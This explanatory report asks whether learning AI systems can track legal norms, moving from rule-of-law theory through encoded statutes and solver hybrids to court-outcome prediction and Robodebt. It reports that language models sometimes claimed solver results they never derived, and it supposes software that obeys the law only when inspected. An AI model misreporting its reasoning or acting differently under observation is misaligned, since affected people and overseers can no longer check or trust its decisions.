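# Could AI systems that learn from data be sensitive to the rule of law?

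## What is the rule of law, and what would it mean for a learning system to be sensitive to it?

The rule of law is the ideal that those who hold power exercise it under public, general and stable rules that bind officials as well as citizens and that people can invoke before independent courts. It is one standard for judging a political system, alongside democracy, human rights and social justice. Ancient Greek writers asked whether the best man or the best laws should govern. In 1689, John Locke contrasted "established standing Laws" with "extemporary Arbitrary Decrees", and in 1885 the English jurist A. V. Dicey wrote that "no man is above the law". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016, revised June 2026) traces this history and describes the basic demand that people in authority act within a framework of well-established public norms, and not on their own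 preferences or ideology. A norm here is a standard for what people ought to do, and it remains valid when they break it.

Agencies, tribunals and courts now use automated tools, many of which are learned systems, whose behaviour comes from fitting data and not only from rules their makers wrote. Part of the tools' appeal comes from an old worry that the rule of law always risks turning back into the rule of men, because people write, interpret and apply every legal rule. Gori's *Law, Rules, Machines* describes a "Rule of Machines" narrative in which automation would remove this risk. Whether automation could do so depends on what the rule of law requires, and philosophers of law disagree about that.

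### Formal, procedural and substantive versions

The best-known formal account comes from the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who listed eight requirements in *The Morality of Law* (1964). *Preserving the rule of law in the era of artificial intelligence (AI)* (Greenstein, 2021) restates them. There must be general rules, not only orders for particular cases. The rules must be published, understandable and consistent with one another, and they must apply only to future conduct. People must be able to comply with them, and the rules must not change constantly. Officials must apply the rules as declared, which Fuller called congruence.

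Nothing on this list concerns the purpose of the rules. Joseph Raz, who developed the formal account in 1977, accepted that the rule of law can therefore serve good or bad purposes. He compared it to sharpness, which is a virtue in a knife whatever the knife is used for. Fuller thought the rule of law was more closely connected to justice. He held that even perverted regimes hesitate to write their cruelties into public law, and he was willing to deny the name of law to a dictatorship whose judges ignored the terms of its statutes and which cured its irregularities retroactively. His critics reply that a law can be impeccably drafted and evenly administered yet hideously unjust, and they cite slave law in the United States and apartheid law in South Africa. The dispute matters for machines because, on Raz's view, a system that faithfully applied an unjust statute would be serving the rule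 of law, and the complaint against it would be about justice.

Automation puts the most strain on the requirements of publicity and congruence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, laws tell citizens what to do and tell officials how to respond when citizens fail to do it. A secret law can still instruct officials while giving citizens no notice. A scoring formula inside an agency's computers can work the same way, since it steers the official response and nobody outside can plan around it. If the formula also departs from the published statute, congruence fails too, however clear and stable the statute is.

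Waldron (2011), in *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure*, argues that people who call for the rule of law often mean legal procedure and the institutions, such as courts, that embody it. Waldron wants a list of procedural principles to match Fuller's list of formal ones. A typical list includes a hearing before an impartial tribunal that must apply existing norms to evidence and argument. The person must have a lawyer and the right to be present, to question witnesses and to argue about how the norms bear on the case. The tribunal must give reasons that respond to what the parties said. Detainees at the American base at Guantanamo Bay were asking for this kind of procedure when they sought to appear before a proper tribunal and answer the evidence against them. Waldron connects such procedures with dignity because a person, unlike a rabid animal or a dilapidated house, has a point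 of view on how a norm applies to them.

The formal and procedural requirements depend on each other, because nobody can argue well under a secret law and a published law is of little use to someone who cannot get a hearing. But the procedural requirements are harder for an automated system to satisfy. Software could apply clear, public rules more consistently than any human office and still give the person affected no chance to be heard.

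Substantive versions add requirements about what the law contains. Tom Bingham, a former Lord Chief Justice of England, argued in 2010 that a state which "savagely represses or persecutes sections of its people" does not observe the rule of law, even if it scrupulously enacts and follows the statutes that authorise the persecution. Ronald Dworkin similarly distinguished a "rule-book" conception, which requires the state to follow its published rules whatever they say, from a "rights" conception, which also requires those rules to recognise people's moral rights. Raz objected that adding all these requirements turns the rule of law into "a complete social philosophy". Defenders of property, democracy and social justice will then each want their own ideal included.

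Raz's objection is especially strong for machines. If the rule of law includes all of justice, no test could separate a system's sensitivity to law from its sensitivity to everything else that matters. The philosopher John Tasioulas prefers a formal conception partly because it gives AI its "best shot" at helping to deliver the rule of law. Defining the rule of law as public, general, stable rules and independent courts covers the formal requirements and the core of the procedural ones. Under this definition, which rights people have depends on the content of the law. Where a constitution protects rights, they are valid law, and a decision-maker who ignores them breaks the law.

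### Norms and regularities

A learned system finds regularities, which are patterns in what people do. An exception weakens a regularity. *Persistent Questions*, the opening chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961) by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, gives the classic account of how a regularity differs from a norm. Everyone in a group may drink tea at breakfast or go to the cinema each week without any rule requiring it, but in the England Hart described, a rule required men to bare their heads in church. Speakers often signal such a rule with words like "must", "should" and "ought", which would be misleading if they meant only to report what people generally do.

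Shapiro, in *What Is the Internal Point of View?* (2006), explains what Hart meant by those words. When people have a rule, they criticise those who depart from it, regard that criticism as legitimate, and treat the pattern of behaviour as a common standard. People who share a habit, such as saying "um", need not do any of this, and may not even know they have the habit.

Hart distinguished two points of view towards a rule. From the internal point of view, a person accepts the rule and uses it to guide and judge conduct. From the external point of view, a person may observe that others follow the rule, and may predict what they will do, without accepting it. *On Hart's Ways* (Finnis, 2007) quotes his example of a red traffic light. An observer who has watched a junction for long enough can treat the light as a sign that cars will stop, and will nearly always be right. The drivers treat it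 as a signal for them to stop, and so as a reason for stopping. If one car runs the light, the observer has to slightly lower their estimate of how likely cars are to stop, but the rule is still just as valid for the drivers, and one of them has broken it.

On Shapiro's reading, taking the internal point of view means accepting a rule, which is a standing commitment to conform to it, to criticise those who do not, to let others criticise on the same ground, and to express all this in evaluative language. Shapiro also corrects two common misreadings. Being an insider is not enough, because someone who obeys only from fear of punishment is an insider too. Moral approval is not required either, because people may accept rules out of self-interest, tradition or a wish to do as others do, and a judge may apply the law simply to collect a salary. A machine's lack of moral conviction would therefore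 not by itself settle whether it could take the internal point of view, though it would still need something that could properly be called commitment.

A norm can also exist without a matching regularity in behavior. Jaywalking may be illegal in a city where everyone does it. Hart explains this by saying that officials accept a further rule, the rule of recognition, which fixes what counts as valid law in that place, and the ban on jaywalking meets its criteria. Someone who recorded only pedestrians' movements would never discover the ban, which would show up instead in the statute book and in how officials treat that book. *Practice and Theory in The Concept of Law* reports a broader objection from Hart's critics, that people can have duties that go beyond their practices. The rule of recognition can account for the jaywalking ban because officials do have a practice in that case. It can't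 account for a duty that no practice supports, and it is disputed whether such duties exist in law, as distinct from morality.

### Law as prediction

More than sixty years before Hart's book, Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., then a judge in Massachusetts and later a justice of the United States Supreme Court, had defended something close to the observer's view. *The Path of the Law* (1897) starts from the idea that people consult lawyers to find out when they risk coming up against the far stronger force of the state. "The object of our study, then, is prediction", Holmes wrote. He advised anyone who wanted to know only the law to look at it as a bad man would, caring about material consequences rather than axioms or moral deductions. Such a man wants to know what the courts of Massachusetts or England are likely to do, and Holmes said that "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact" were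 what he meant by the law.

These prophecies were based on reports, treatises and statutes going back six hundred years. To a modern reader this looks much like the plan for a machine-learning project, with past cases, an outcome to predict and a client who needs the prediction.

Hart thought that claims like Holmes's exaggerated neglected truths, and he conceded that the predictability of punishment is an important aspect of legal rules. But he objected that a judge cannot treat a rule as a statement that judges are likely to punish, as a spectator might. A judge who punishes an offender takes the rule as a guide and the breach as the reason for the punishment. In Hart's words, quoted by Finnis, a judge's statement that a rule is valid is "not a prophecy of but part of the reason for his decision". First Things' *What Is Law?* similarly argues that a good judge who faces a disputed question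 gets no help from being told that the law is a prediction of his own ruling. Another difficulty is that courts exist only because some law sets them up, so one cannot explain all law as a forecast of what courts do.

According to *Seeing Tort Law from the Internal Point of View* (2006), legal philosophers widely credit Hart with demolishing Holmes's prediction theory, although Holmes's thinking still dominates academic work on tort, the law of civil wrongs. The theory seems right for legal advice but wrong for judging. A client who wants to know her chances needs a forecast, as Holmes had in mind, and a learned system that forecasts well can give her one. If an authority then puts that system in the judge's place, there is no longer a court's decision to predict, and the person whose case it decides wants to know whether the decision is correct under the law.

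### How a system learns from data

The basic method is supervised learning. Suppose that an agency wants software to decide claims for a housing benefit. Engineers collect n past claims. For each claim i they record a description x_i (income, household size, address) and a label y_i, here "granted" or "refused". They choose a type of function f that turns a description into an output, with adjustable numbers θ inside it called parameters, and a measure of error called the loss. A training procedure then adjusts θ to make the average error on the examples small:

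(1/n) Σ loss( f_θ(x_i), y_i )

The engineers test the fitted function on claims that they held back from training. If it does well enough, the agency runs it on new claims that nobody has labeled yet. The method relies on the new claims resembling the old ones. What the function learns also depends on what the labels record. If they record what officials did, the function learns to reproduce the officials' pattern, including their mistakes. The data contain legal judgments if a panel of lawyers labeled each claim by what the statute required, but the function still extracts a pattern from those judgments.

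A language model is a system that learns from large amounts of text to produce text. In the first stage of training, the model receives a passage, and the label is the next word or fragment in the text. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes the common approach, in which people and other AI systems evaluate the model's outputs against specifications, typically written by the developer, and training moves the model towards outputs that fit them better. The paper is about legal alignment, the design of AI systems that operate in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods.

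### Three senses of sensitivity

Calling such a system sensitive to law could mean several things. The three-part division below is this report's own, though it borrows from Hart and Waldron.

In the weakest sense, a system is sensitive to the law if it matches the law, meaning that its outputs agree with what the law requires in the cases tested. Suppose the housing statute grants the benefit to every household with an income below 20,000, and the software answers 98 of 100 test claims correctly. That result is useful, but it doesn't show how the software reached its answers. If most poor households in the city live in two postal districts, a function that looked mainly at addresses could score almost as well, yet it would wrongly deny the benefit to a poor family on a rich street. Similarly, someone who watches Holmes's bad man only while the police are nearby sees only that his behavior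 matches the law.

Tracking legal reasons is a stronger sense, and one can state it as a test. Treat the decision-maker as a function f(facts, law). Its output should change when the legally relevant facts or the valid law change in a way that alters the correct answer. It should stay fixed when only irrelevant facts change. The test therefore works on pairs of cases. Take a household with an income of 19,000, to which the software correctly grants the benefit, and alter one thing at a time:

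| Change | Kind of change | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Income rises to 21,000 | Relevant fact | Switches to refusal |
| Claimant has a different surname | Irrelevant fact | Stays the same |
| Parliament lowers the limit to 18,000 | Valid law | Switches to refusal |
| A newspaper calls for a limit of 18,000 | Not valid law | Stays the same |

An address-based function fails as soon as the income changes. Many systems would fail on the act of parliament for the simpler reason that a function fitted to past decisions may have no input for the law. Such a function is f(facts), with the old law implicit in its parameters, so an amendment makes no difference until someone retrains it. A language model can at least receive the text of the new statute along with the facts.

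The test is limited because which facts are relevant is itself a legal question. A claimant's nationality may decide the case under one statute and be a forbidden ground under another, so there is no fixed list of irrelevant facts. The tester must also know the correct answer before and after the change. In hard cases, where competent lawyers disagree about that answer, the tester can often check only that irrelevant facts, such as a surname, make no difference.

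Whether someone is being watched also normally has no bearing on what the law requires of them, and the bad man fails the test because his conduct depends on it. As Shapiro notes, someone who sees only threats in the law will feel free to disobey once he thinks he can escape punishment. Software that behaved lawfully only under inspection would fail in the same way.

The strongest sense of sensitivity is answerability, in which the decision-maker treats the norm as a standard for its own conduct, justifies itself by that norm, and can be corrected under it. Treating the norm as a standard is Hart's internal point of view. Justification and correction belong to Waldron's procedures, in which a person can dispute both the facts and what the rule means, since, as Hildebrandt's *The texture of text-driven normativity* argues, the texts that state legal norms stay open to contest. Fluent use of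 "must" and "ought" is good evidence that a person accepts a norm, but it does not show that a model trained on legal writing meets any of these conditions, because the model will produce those words simply because they are common in that writing.

Answerability also doesn't require a decision-maker to match the law every time. A judge who misreads the housing statute is still answerable for the decision, because the family can appeal, point to the words of the statute and use the judge's written reasons to show where the mistake lies.

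## How can legal norms be written down for a machine to apply?

The oldest way to make a machine apply a legal norm is to write the law's rules by hand in a formal language and have a program work out what follows for a particular person. The program learns nothing from data. Anyone who knows the notation can compare the rules with the statute, and when the statute is amended, someone can update the program by editing the affected lines. How closely the program follows the statute depends on how much of the statute the notation can express.

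An invented statute makes the difficulty easy to see. A resident with an income under 1,000 a month is entitled to an allowance, and the authority may also grant the allowance where refusal would cause undue hardship. The income clause goes into code almost word for word:

```
X is entitled to the allowance for month M
    if X is a resident in M
    and X has income Y in M
    and Y < 1,000
```

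The variables X, Y and M stand for any person, sum of money and month. Logicians call a rule with one conclusion and any number of conditions a Horn clause, and a program in the language Prolog is a collection of such clauses. To determine whether Anna is entitled for March, Prolog works backwards from the conclusion and checks each condition using a stored fact, another rule, a calculation or an answer from the user. If all the conditions hold, the entitlement follows. Anna's postal district can't affect the result, because the rule doesn't mention it.

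### The British Nationality Act in Prolog

In the summer of 1983, a group at Imperial College London set out to write a real statute, the British Nationality Act 1981, as a computer program. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) reports that Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the act's 73 pages in two months without expert legal help. The group estimated the complete program at about 500 rules. The act was a favourable case because it consists largely of definitions, is mostly self-contained, and was then too new to have any case law.

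Under the act's opening clause, a person born in the United Kingdom after the act came into force is a citizen if, at the time of the birth, a parent was a citizen or settled in the country. Later provisions make this harder to write as a single rule. One subsection applies to people who are not citizens under the earlier ones, so the program has to record when and under which provision each person became a citizen. Section 50 counts a man as the father of his legitimate children only, and section 47 makes some children legitimate when their parents later marry. Because a man can therefore become a father in law after the child is born, every rule that mentions parents has to use "Z is a parent of X on date D" instead of "Z is a parent of X".

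The group called this formalisation by trial and error, and saw no alternative to it for laws that already exist. A computer can check that a conclusion follows from the rules, but the group pointed out that no equally rigorous method can justify the rules themselves.

When a user asked how the finished program had reached an answer, it gave the chain of rules and facts behind it, down to the section of the act. The act doesn't define some of its phrases, such as "sufficient knowledge of English". The program assumed that these phrases applied and gave a qualified answer, for instance that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. The group handled official discretion in much the same way. Where the Secretary of State may extend a twelve-month limit to six years, they wrote one rule for the ordinary case and another with the extra condition that the Secretary of State has decided to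 do so.

### Obligation and permission

The income rule states who qualifies, but not what anyone must then do. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, adds an operator O, so that "O p" means that p is obligatory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) gives the traditional definitions of permission and prohibition. Something is permitted if its opposite is not obligatory, and forbidden if its opposite is obligatory. In the logic of necessity, whatever is necessary is also true, but in deontic logic "p" does not follow from "O p", because people break their obligations. The notation thus keeps norms distinct from regularities, since "the authority ought to pay Anna" remains true even if the authority fails to pay her in March.

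Duties that arise from the breach of other duties cause trouble. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* (2022) has the everyday example of a library user who must pay a fine if the books are late. Logicians usually work with a grimmer one, the gentle murderer:

1. You ought not to kill.
2. If you kill, you ought to kill gently.
3. Killing gently entails killing.
4. You kill.

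Lines 2 and 4 imply a duty to kill gently. In standard deontic logic, whatever an obligatory act entails is also obligatory, so by line 3 you have a duty to kill. This contradicts line 1, because the standard system doesn't allow conflicting obligations. Yet the four sentences make sense together in English. Prakken and Sartor (2015), in *Law and Logic*, review the usual solution, which is to make obligations conditional. "You ought to kill gently, given that you kill" is then true if, of all the situations in which you kill, the best are ones in which you kill gently. They add that the puzzle seldom troubles lawyers, because criminal law has a single duty not to kill and sets different punishments for different killings.

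The permission operator alone cannot represent the "may" in the hardship clause. Permission in the weak sense is only the absence of a prohibition, whereas the clause expressly allows the grant. The clause also confers what lawyers call a power, because the authority's decision creates an entitlement that the applicant did not have before. Logicians can represent all of this and state the authority's position exactly, but their representation would not specify which applicants should get the money.

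### Exceptions, and statutes in code today

Legislation often states a general rule and lists the exceptions elsewhere. For example, an offer and an acceptance make a binding contract, unless the person accepting was insane. In ordinary deductive logic, a new premise never removes a conclusion, so the contract would stay binding even after the insanity was discovered. Legal rules need a logic in which new information can overturn a conclusion. One technique adds "unless there is an exception" to every rule. Another ranks the rules, so that the insanity rule overrides the contract rule when both apply.

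Prolog's version of "unless" treats a statement as false when the program cannot prove it, which is reasonable if the statute lists every exception. This goes wrong in the nationality act, where a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". If nobody knows who the parents are, the program cannot prove that either of them qualifies, so it concludes that neither does. It then takes the contrary as shown and denies citizenship to the child whom the provision protects. Sergot and colleagues avoided this by having the program ask the user about the parents' status. They also noticed that if someone later identified the parents and neither qualified, the program would have to withdraw its conclusion, and the drafters had made no provision for that.

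Catala, a newer language, is built around this pattern of general rules and ranked exceptions. *Catala* (2021), the paper that introduced the language, includes a proof that the method for converting Catala programs into ordinary code preserves their meaning. The language's designers used it to express complex sections of the US tax code and the calculation of French family benefits.

Several governments, including those of France, New Zealand and New South Wales, have run "rules as code" projects, in which officials write an executable version of a law, sometimes while they are still drafting the text. The work is still laborious. According to *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026), experts write systems such as OpenFisca and PolicyEngine-US by hand, and the latter covers several years of American tax rules. Past rules are needed because an official who decides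 a claim in June may have to apply the rule in force in March. Language models cannot yet do this upkeep reliably. In a test cited by the same paper, they got only half of the individual steps exactly right when merging amendments into German statutes.

Prakken and Sartor report that rule-based systems have greatly reduced errors in benefit offices caused by officials' incomplete knowledge of the regulations and their difficulty with complicated conditions. However, *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites Australian commentators who find that only prescriptive rules are easy to put into code, and that a person has to decide wherever a provision calls for judgement.

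### Why "undue hardship" resists encoding

The hardship clause can take the same form as the income clause if one copies the nationality program's treatment of discretion:

```
X receives the allowance for month M
    if refusing X for M would cause undue hardship
    and the authority decides to grant it
```

Nothing is wrong with this rule, but a program that runs it needs an official to answer the only two questions in the case: whether the hardship would be undue, and then whether the authority will grant the allowance.

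A programmer could define hardship as undue when rent takes more than half of a person's income. A father who earns 1,050, pays a low rent and spends 400 a month on his child's medicine would then get nothing. A woman who earns 1,200, pays 700 in rent and has large savings would qualify, although a refusal would hardly hurt her. The programmer can add conditions about medicine and savings, but other applicants will have hardships that the definition still misses, such as a flooded house or a brother in prison. Each version of the definition is a clear rule, but not the rule that the legislature enacted.

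Hart called this feature of legal language open texture. A ban on vehicles in a park plainly covers a family car, but the word "vehicle" does not settle whether the ban covers a bicycle or a child's pedal car. Legislators often choose words like "undue" or "unreasonable" because they cannot foresee every situation. In the invented statute, the income limit makes most decisions predictable but produces some harsh results just above 1,000, which the hardship clause allows the authority to correct. Replacing that clause with a fixed formula would produce harsh results in other cases.

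Open texture also affects the income clause. It can be unclear whether a student who spends a term abroad is a resident, or whether a loan from an uncle is income. The clause looked complete in code because it is obvious how "resident" and "income" apply to most people. The difference between the two clauses is therefore one of degree, though a large one, since an official has to interpret the hardship rule every time and the income rule only occasionally.

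### Comparing cases by their factors

Lawyers faced with a vague term look at how earlier decision-makers applied it. Two programs for American trade-secret disputes, Ashley's HYPO and Aleven's CATO, modelled this reasoning. They described each case by factors, typical patterns of fact that favour one side. For example, it counts towards a finding of misuse if the owner took steps to protect the secret, and against one if a competitor could have worked the secret out by taking the product apart.

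Prakken and Sartor had earlier proposed a way to turn such cases into logic. The factors on each side form a rule, and the court's decision supplies a ranking of the two rules. Applied to the allowance, suppose that the authority once granted it to a woman with high medical costs and a dependent child, although she had savings and lived with relatives. The record of that decision is a priority:

{medical costs, dependent child} > {savings, lives with relatives}

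A second applicant has the same medical costs, a child and savings, but lives alone. Her case is at least as strong in every respect, so the authority must grant her the allowance to be consistent. A third applicant has medical costs but no child, lives with relatives and recently gave up a job. The old decision does not settle this case, because one favourable factor is missing and there is a new unfavourable one. In work by Horty that Prakken and Sartor describe, the authority may either follow the precedent and grant the allowance or distinguish the precedent and refuse, since both choices are consistent with the record. If it grants the allowance, that decision joins the record, and the authority can't then refuse an identical fourth applicant without overruling itself.

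In practice, courts distinguish precedents by adding exceptions to their rules. New Hampshire's precedents allowed employers to fire workers without fixed contracts for any reason or none. In *Monge v. Beebe Rubber Company* (1974), a foreman had fired Olga Monge because she refused to go out with him. The state's supreme court added an exception for firings motivated by bad faith, malice or retaliation.

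In *Logical Models of Legal Argumentation*, Prakken draws the general lesson that several aspects of legal reasoning which people often say cannot be formalised "can very well be formalised". He is right about the structure of the reasoning. The model identifies which precedents bind, which leave a choice, and what each choice commits the authority to. It does not decide the third applicant's case, because the record allows both outcomes. People must also draw up the list of factors and decide which are present, and "high medical costs" is itself open-textured.

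### Language models as translators

Prolog cannot read an applicant's letter, and encoding a statute by hand takes a long time. Researchers now use language models for both tasks. In these hybrid systems, the language model translates the statute, the facts or both into logic, and a program called a solver then derives conclusions mechanically.

Much of the testing uses SARA, a set of nine sections of the US tax code, edited to remove ambiguity, with 376 invented cases. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) took the 100 cases that require a tax calculation and had models write the whole Prolog program, including the rules. If the program failed to run, the system gave no answer. OpenAI's o3 went from 56 correct and 44 wrong answers on its own to 75 correct, 15 wrong and 10 abstentions with Prolog. GPT-5 went from 76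 correct and 24 wrong to 53 correct, 13 wrong and 34 abstentions. The researchers then estimated the cost of errors and abstentions, counting overpaid tax and official penalties for wrong answers and $270 for each abstention, the average American's yearly expense of filing taxes. By this measure GPT-5 also did better with Prolog, despite giving fewer correct answers, with an average cost of about $123 per return compared with $299 without it.

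Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, gave the solver rules that people had already encoded, so that the models only had to translate the facts. These are some of their accuracy figures, in per cent:

| Model | Yes/no questions, model alone | Yes/no questions, with solver | Tax sums, model alone | Tax sums, with solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.5 | 82.0 | 10.4 | 82.3 |
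| GPT-5.2 | 89.7 | 85.7 | 72.9 | 87.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.9 | 86.8 | 81.3 | 87.5 |

The solver helped with arithmetic but made results slightly worse elsewhere. Newer models have less to gain from it, and the strongest models of late 2026 may have even less. But the high scores of models working without the solver are partly suspect. Gemini 3 Pro could pick out the original wording of the test cases so reliably that the researchers estimated its prior exposure to them at about 90%.

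They therefore changed the numbers in the statutes and recalculated the answers. This is close to the test for tracking legal reasons, since the output should follow the valid law. On yes/no questions that involve calculation, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 98% to 85% without the solver and stayed at 95% with it. Accuracy held steady with the solver because it received the amended rules already in code. But on tax calculations under the changed rules, o4-mini fell from 85% to 69% even with the solver.

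Translating the law itself is harder, but it can succeed where someone can check the result. *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and Wei, 2026) converted American tax forms and their instructions into programs. The best model alone reached 66% accuracy. When the system compared each cell of a form with tax returns that people had prepared, and repaired the errors it found, it got all 51 held-out returns completely right. Few areas of law have such completed examples to check against. Prose statutes also contain exceptions to exceptions, and *Confidently Wrong* (2026), which returns to the British Nationality Act, finds that language models fail on chains of "unless".

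The problem of meaning also arises in contracts. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) examined whether given statements follow from clauses in real confidentiality agreements. One clause covers all information disclosed in any form. A lawyer will take that to include spoken information, but in strict logic this follows only with the added premise that speech is a form of disclosure. When the researchers relabelled 400 examples by strict logic, 71 statements that earlier annotators had accepted no longer counted as following from the clauses. Their two annotators used the same definitions but agreed on only 81% of labels. Someone has to decide which unstated premises the law permits, because the solver only works out what follows from the premises it is given.

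The same experiment showed how a hybrid can mislead its users. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 63% when it answered directly, 75% when a real solver worked from its translation, and 83% when it wrote the translation and then reported a result itself. All five models sometimes reported results that the solver did not support, without carrying out the formal reasoning. The answers were often right, but the proof that appeared to support them did not exist, so anyone challenging such an answer would be examining reasoning that had not produced it.

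### Training on worlds that a solver can check

Solvers can also supply the training data. *NormWorlds-CF* (Zhang, 2026) generated small artificial worlds, each with facts, rules, a ranking of the rules and a question. In one example, apprentices may not enter an archive, anyone on an emergency rescue may, and the rescue rule ranks higher. Alice is an apprentice on a rescue, so she may enter. Removing the emergency changes the answer to forbidden, removing the ranking leaves the conflict unresolved, and adding an irrelevant fact changes nothing. The solver computes every answer, so no person or language model has to judge them.

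A small model that Zhang trained only on final answers got 100% of verdicts right but gave the correct supporting rules and facts in 10% of cases. It scored zero when it had to reject a wrong verdict and identify the error. Training on proofs raised the score for supporting rules and facts to 100% but left the rejection score at zero. Adding examples of rejection to the training raised the rejection score to 95%. The zeros are somewhat harsh, because the scoring was all-or-nothing and the models got parts of the task right. Still, the model trained only on answers had very little ability to defend or criticise a verdict, despite its perfect accuracy.

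The skill did not generalize well. In a later task, models had to identify which of four kinds of edit separated two worlds. When the worlds' rules had an unfamiliar structure, models trained with the best method were right 26% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed.

### Robodebt

A solver guarantees only that its conclusions follow from the rules it is given. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Its rule was wrong, even though it was simple arithmetic that any programmer could have read.

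Australian law set a person's benefit according to what they earned in each fortnight, but the tax office held totals for longer periods, often a whole year. When a total did not match the earnings a person had reported, and they did not supply payslips or other details, the system divided the total evenly among the fortnights and treated the average as actual income. For example, a man might be out of work for 13 fortnights, correctly report no income and draw benefits, then find a job and earn $2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. His total for the year would be $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight, so the system would record $1,000 of undeclared income for every fortnight on benefits and raise a debt. The method worked for people with steady earnings, but many people on benefits have casual or seasonal jobs.

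It was unlawful because a person owed a debt only if they had received more than the statute allowed in a particular fortnight. An annual average is not evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight, so officials had no basis for concluding that the money was owed. The government conceded this in November 2019, in a Federal Court case that Deanna Amato had brought. When the court approved a class action settlement in 2021, it said the government had wrongly claimed about 1.76 billion Australian dollars from some 433,000 people.

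The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, under the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging of this kind would not comply with the legislation, and the proposal to Cabinet left out the need to change the law, so the error was not an accident of programming. The scheme also put the burden on recipients to disprove debts, sometimes with payslips several years old. The commission recommended that agencies which automate decisions make their business rules and algorithms available for independent experts to examine.

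## What does a system learn from past legal decisions?

The officials behind Robodebt wrote down a rule and got it wrong. Engineers can avoid writing rules altogether by fitting a function to decisions that courts or agencies have already made. Researchers call this outcome prediction, or legal judgment prediction. Given a description x of a new case, the system estimates

P(outcome | x)

which is the probability of each possible outcome for a case with that description. If officials granted 90 of 100 past applications that looked exactly alike, the best-fitting estimate for the next such application is 0.9. Few real cases are exactly alike, so the learning method has to pool cases that are similar in some ways and different in others. The labels record what courts or officials did, so this is the kind of forecast that Holmes thought a client wanted.

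### Two early studies

Two studies from the mid-2010s are still the usual starting point. *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues, 2016) used 584 cases from the Strasbourg court, which hears complaints against states under the European Convention on Human Rights. The cases concerned inhuman treatment, fair trials and private life. The court had found a violation in half of them, so a guess would be right 50% of the time.

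The researchers counted the most frequent words and short phrases in the judgments and grouped phrases into topics when they appeared in similar contexts. They then fitted a linear classifier, which gives each phrase or topic a weight, adds up the weights for a case, and predicts a violation if the total is high enough. They trained it on nine tenths of the cases and tested it on the rest, repeating this ten times with a different tenth each time. The best version predicted 79% of cases correctly on average. Some of its weights make legal sense. Words about prison conditions, such as "detainee" and "overcrowding", counted towards a violation, while words about the length of a prison sentence counted against one. The court seldom treats a long sentence as inhuman in itself.

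The part of a judgment that describes the circumstances of the case predicted the outcome better than the part that contains the legal arguments (76% against 62%). Aletras and colleagues took this as some support for legal realism, the view that policy, morality and sympathy also influence judges, over formalism, the view that judges decide only by legal rules and precedents. The support is weak because, as they point out, many of the cases had no separate section of legal argument. A formalist would also expect the facts to predict the outcome, because legal rules specify which outcomes follow from which facts.

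Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2016), in *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*, used a database of US Supreme Court cases rather than the text of judgments. Experts had coded each case by features such as the issue, the court it came from and the political direction of that court's decision. The paper also used each justice's record, including how often he or she had voted to reverse lower courts. Its model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each sorting cases by a series of simple questions. The model predicted the court's decisions for every term from 1816 to 2015, using only earlier terms as training data.

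The random forest correctly predicted 70.2% of some 28,000 case outcomes and 71.9% of the justices' votes. Guessing the most common result of the previous ten terms was right for 67.5% of outcomes and 66.2% of votes. The researchers chose the ten-term window with hindsight, which helped this baseline, but the model's gain on case outcomes was still less than three percentage points. The model also did less well against simple baselines after John Roberts became chief justice in 2005. None of its inputs contained the wording of a statute or a lawyer's argument, so its success is evidence that the justices' behaviour has patterns, but is weak evidence about whether a machine can apply the law.

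### Facts written after the decision

By 2023 many papers reported predicting court decisions with more than 90% accuracy. *Legal Judgment Prediction* (Medvedeva and McBride, 2023) reviewed 171 papers from the previous ten years and found that only 12 used data suitable for predicting a future decision. Most of the others took the facts from the published judgment. Judges write that account after deciding which witnesses to believe and which facts matter, so it can favour the result, and it isn't available to a lawyer advising a client before the hearing.

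*Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols, 2023) distinguishes three tasks that papers had all called prediction. Outcome identification means finding the verdict in the text of a judgment. Outcome-based categorisation means sorting judgments by their verdicts using the rest of the text. Outcome forecasting means predicting decisions that no court has made yet. By these definitions, the Supreme Court study is a forecast and the Strasbourg study is not. Aletras and colleagues acknowledged that they used the judgments as a "crude" proxy because they could not get the original applications, and argued that the parties in Strasbourg seldom dispute the facts.

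A later experiment on the same court suggests that the proxy was poor. Medvedeva and McBride report that a model's F1 score was 0.92 on facts from final judgments but only 0.64 on facts that the court had published before deciding. F1 combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives it finds, and has a maximum of 1. Part of the drop may instead be because early documents can lack information that the court later relied on. The 12 suitable papers reported accuracies between 56% and 79%.

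How much do such models depend on wording that gives the result away? Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, tested this on 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal. One of their best models used 5,000 three-word phrases from summaries of the claims and facts. A language model picked out 200 of these phrases as likely to reveal the outcome, such as "claimant failed to". The researchers then trained and tested the classifier with and without them. The scores are F1 averaged over wins, losses and other outcomes, on a scale of 0 to 100:

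| Training | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All phrases | All phrases | 62.3 |
| Only the 200 giveaway phrases | Only those phrases | 56.1 |
| All phrases | Giveaways removed | 60.9 |
| Giveaways removed | Giveaways removed | 61.6 |

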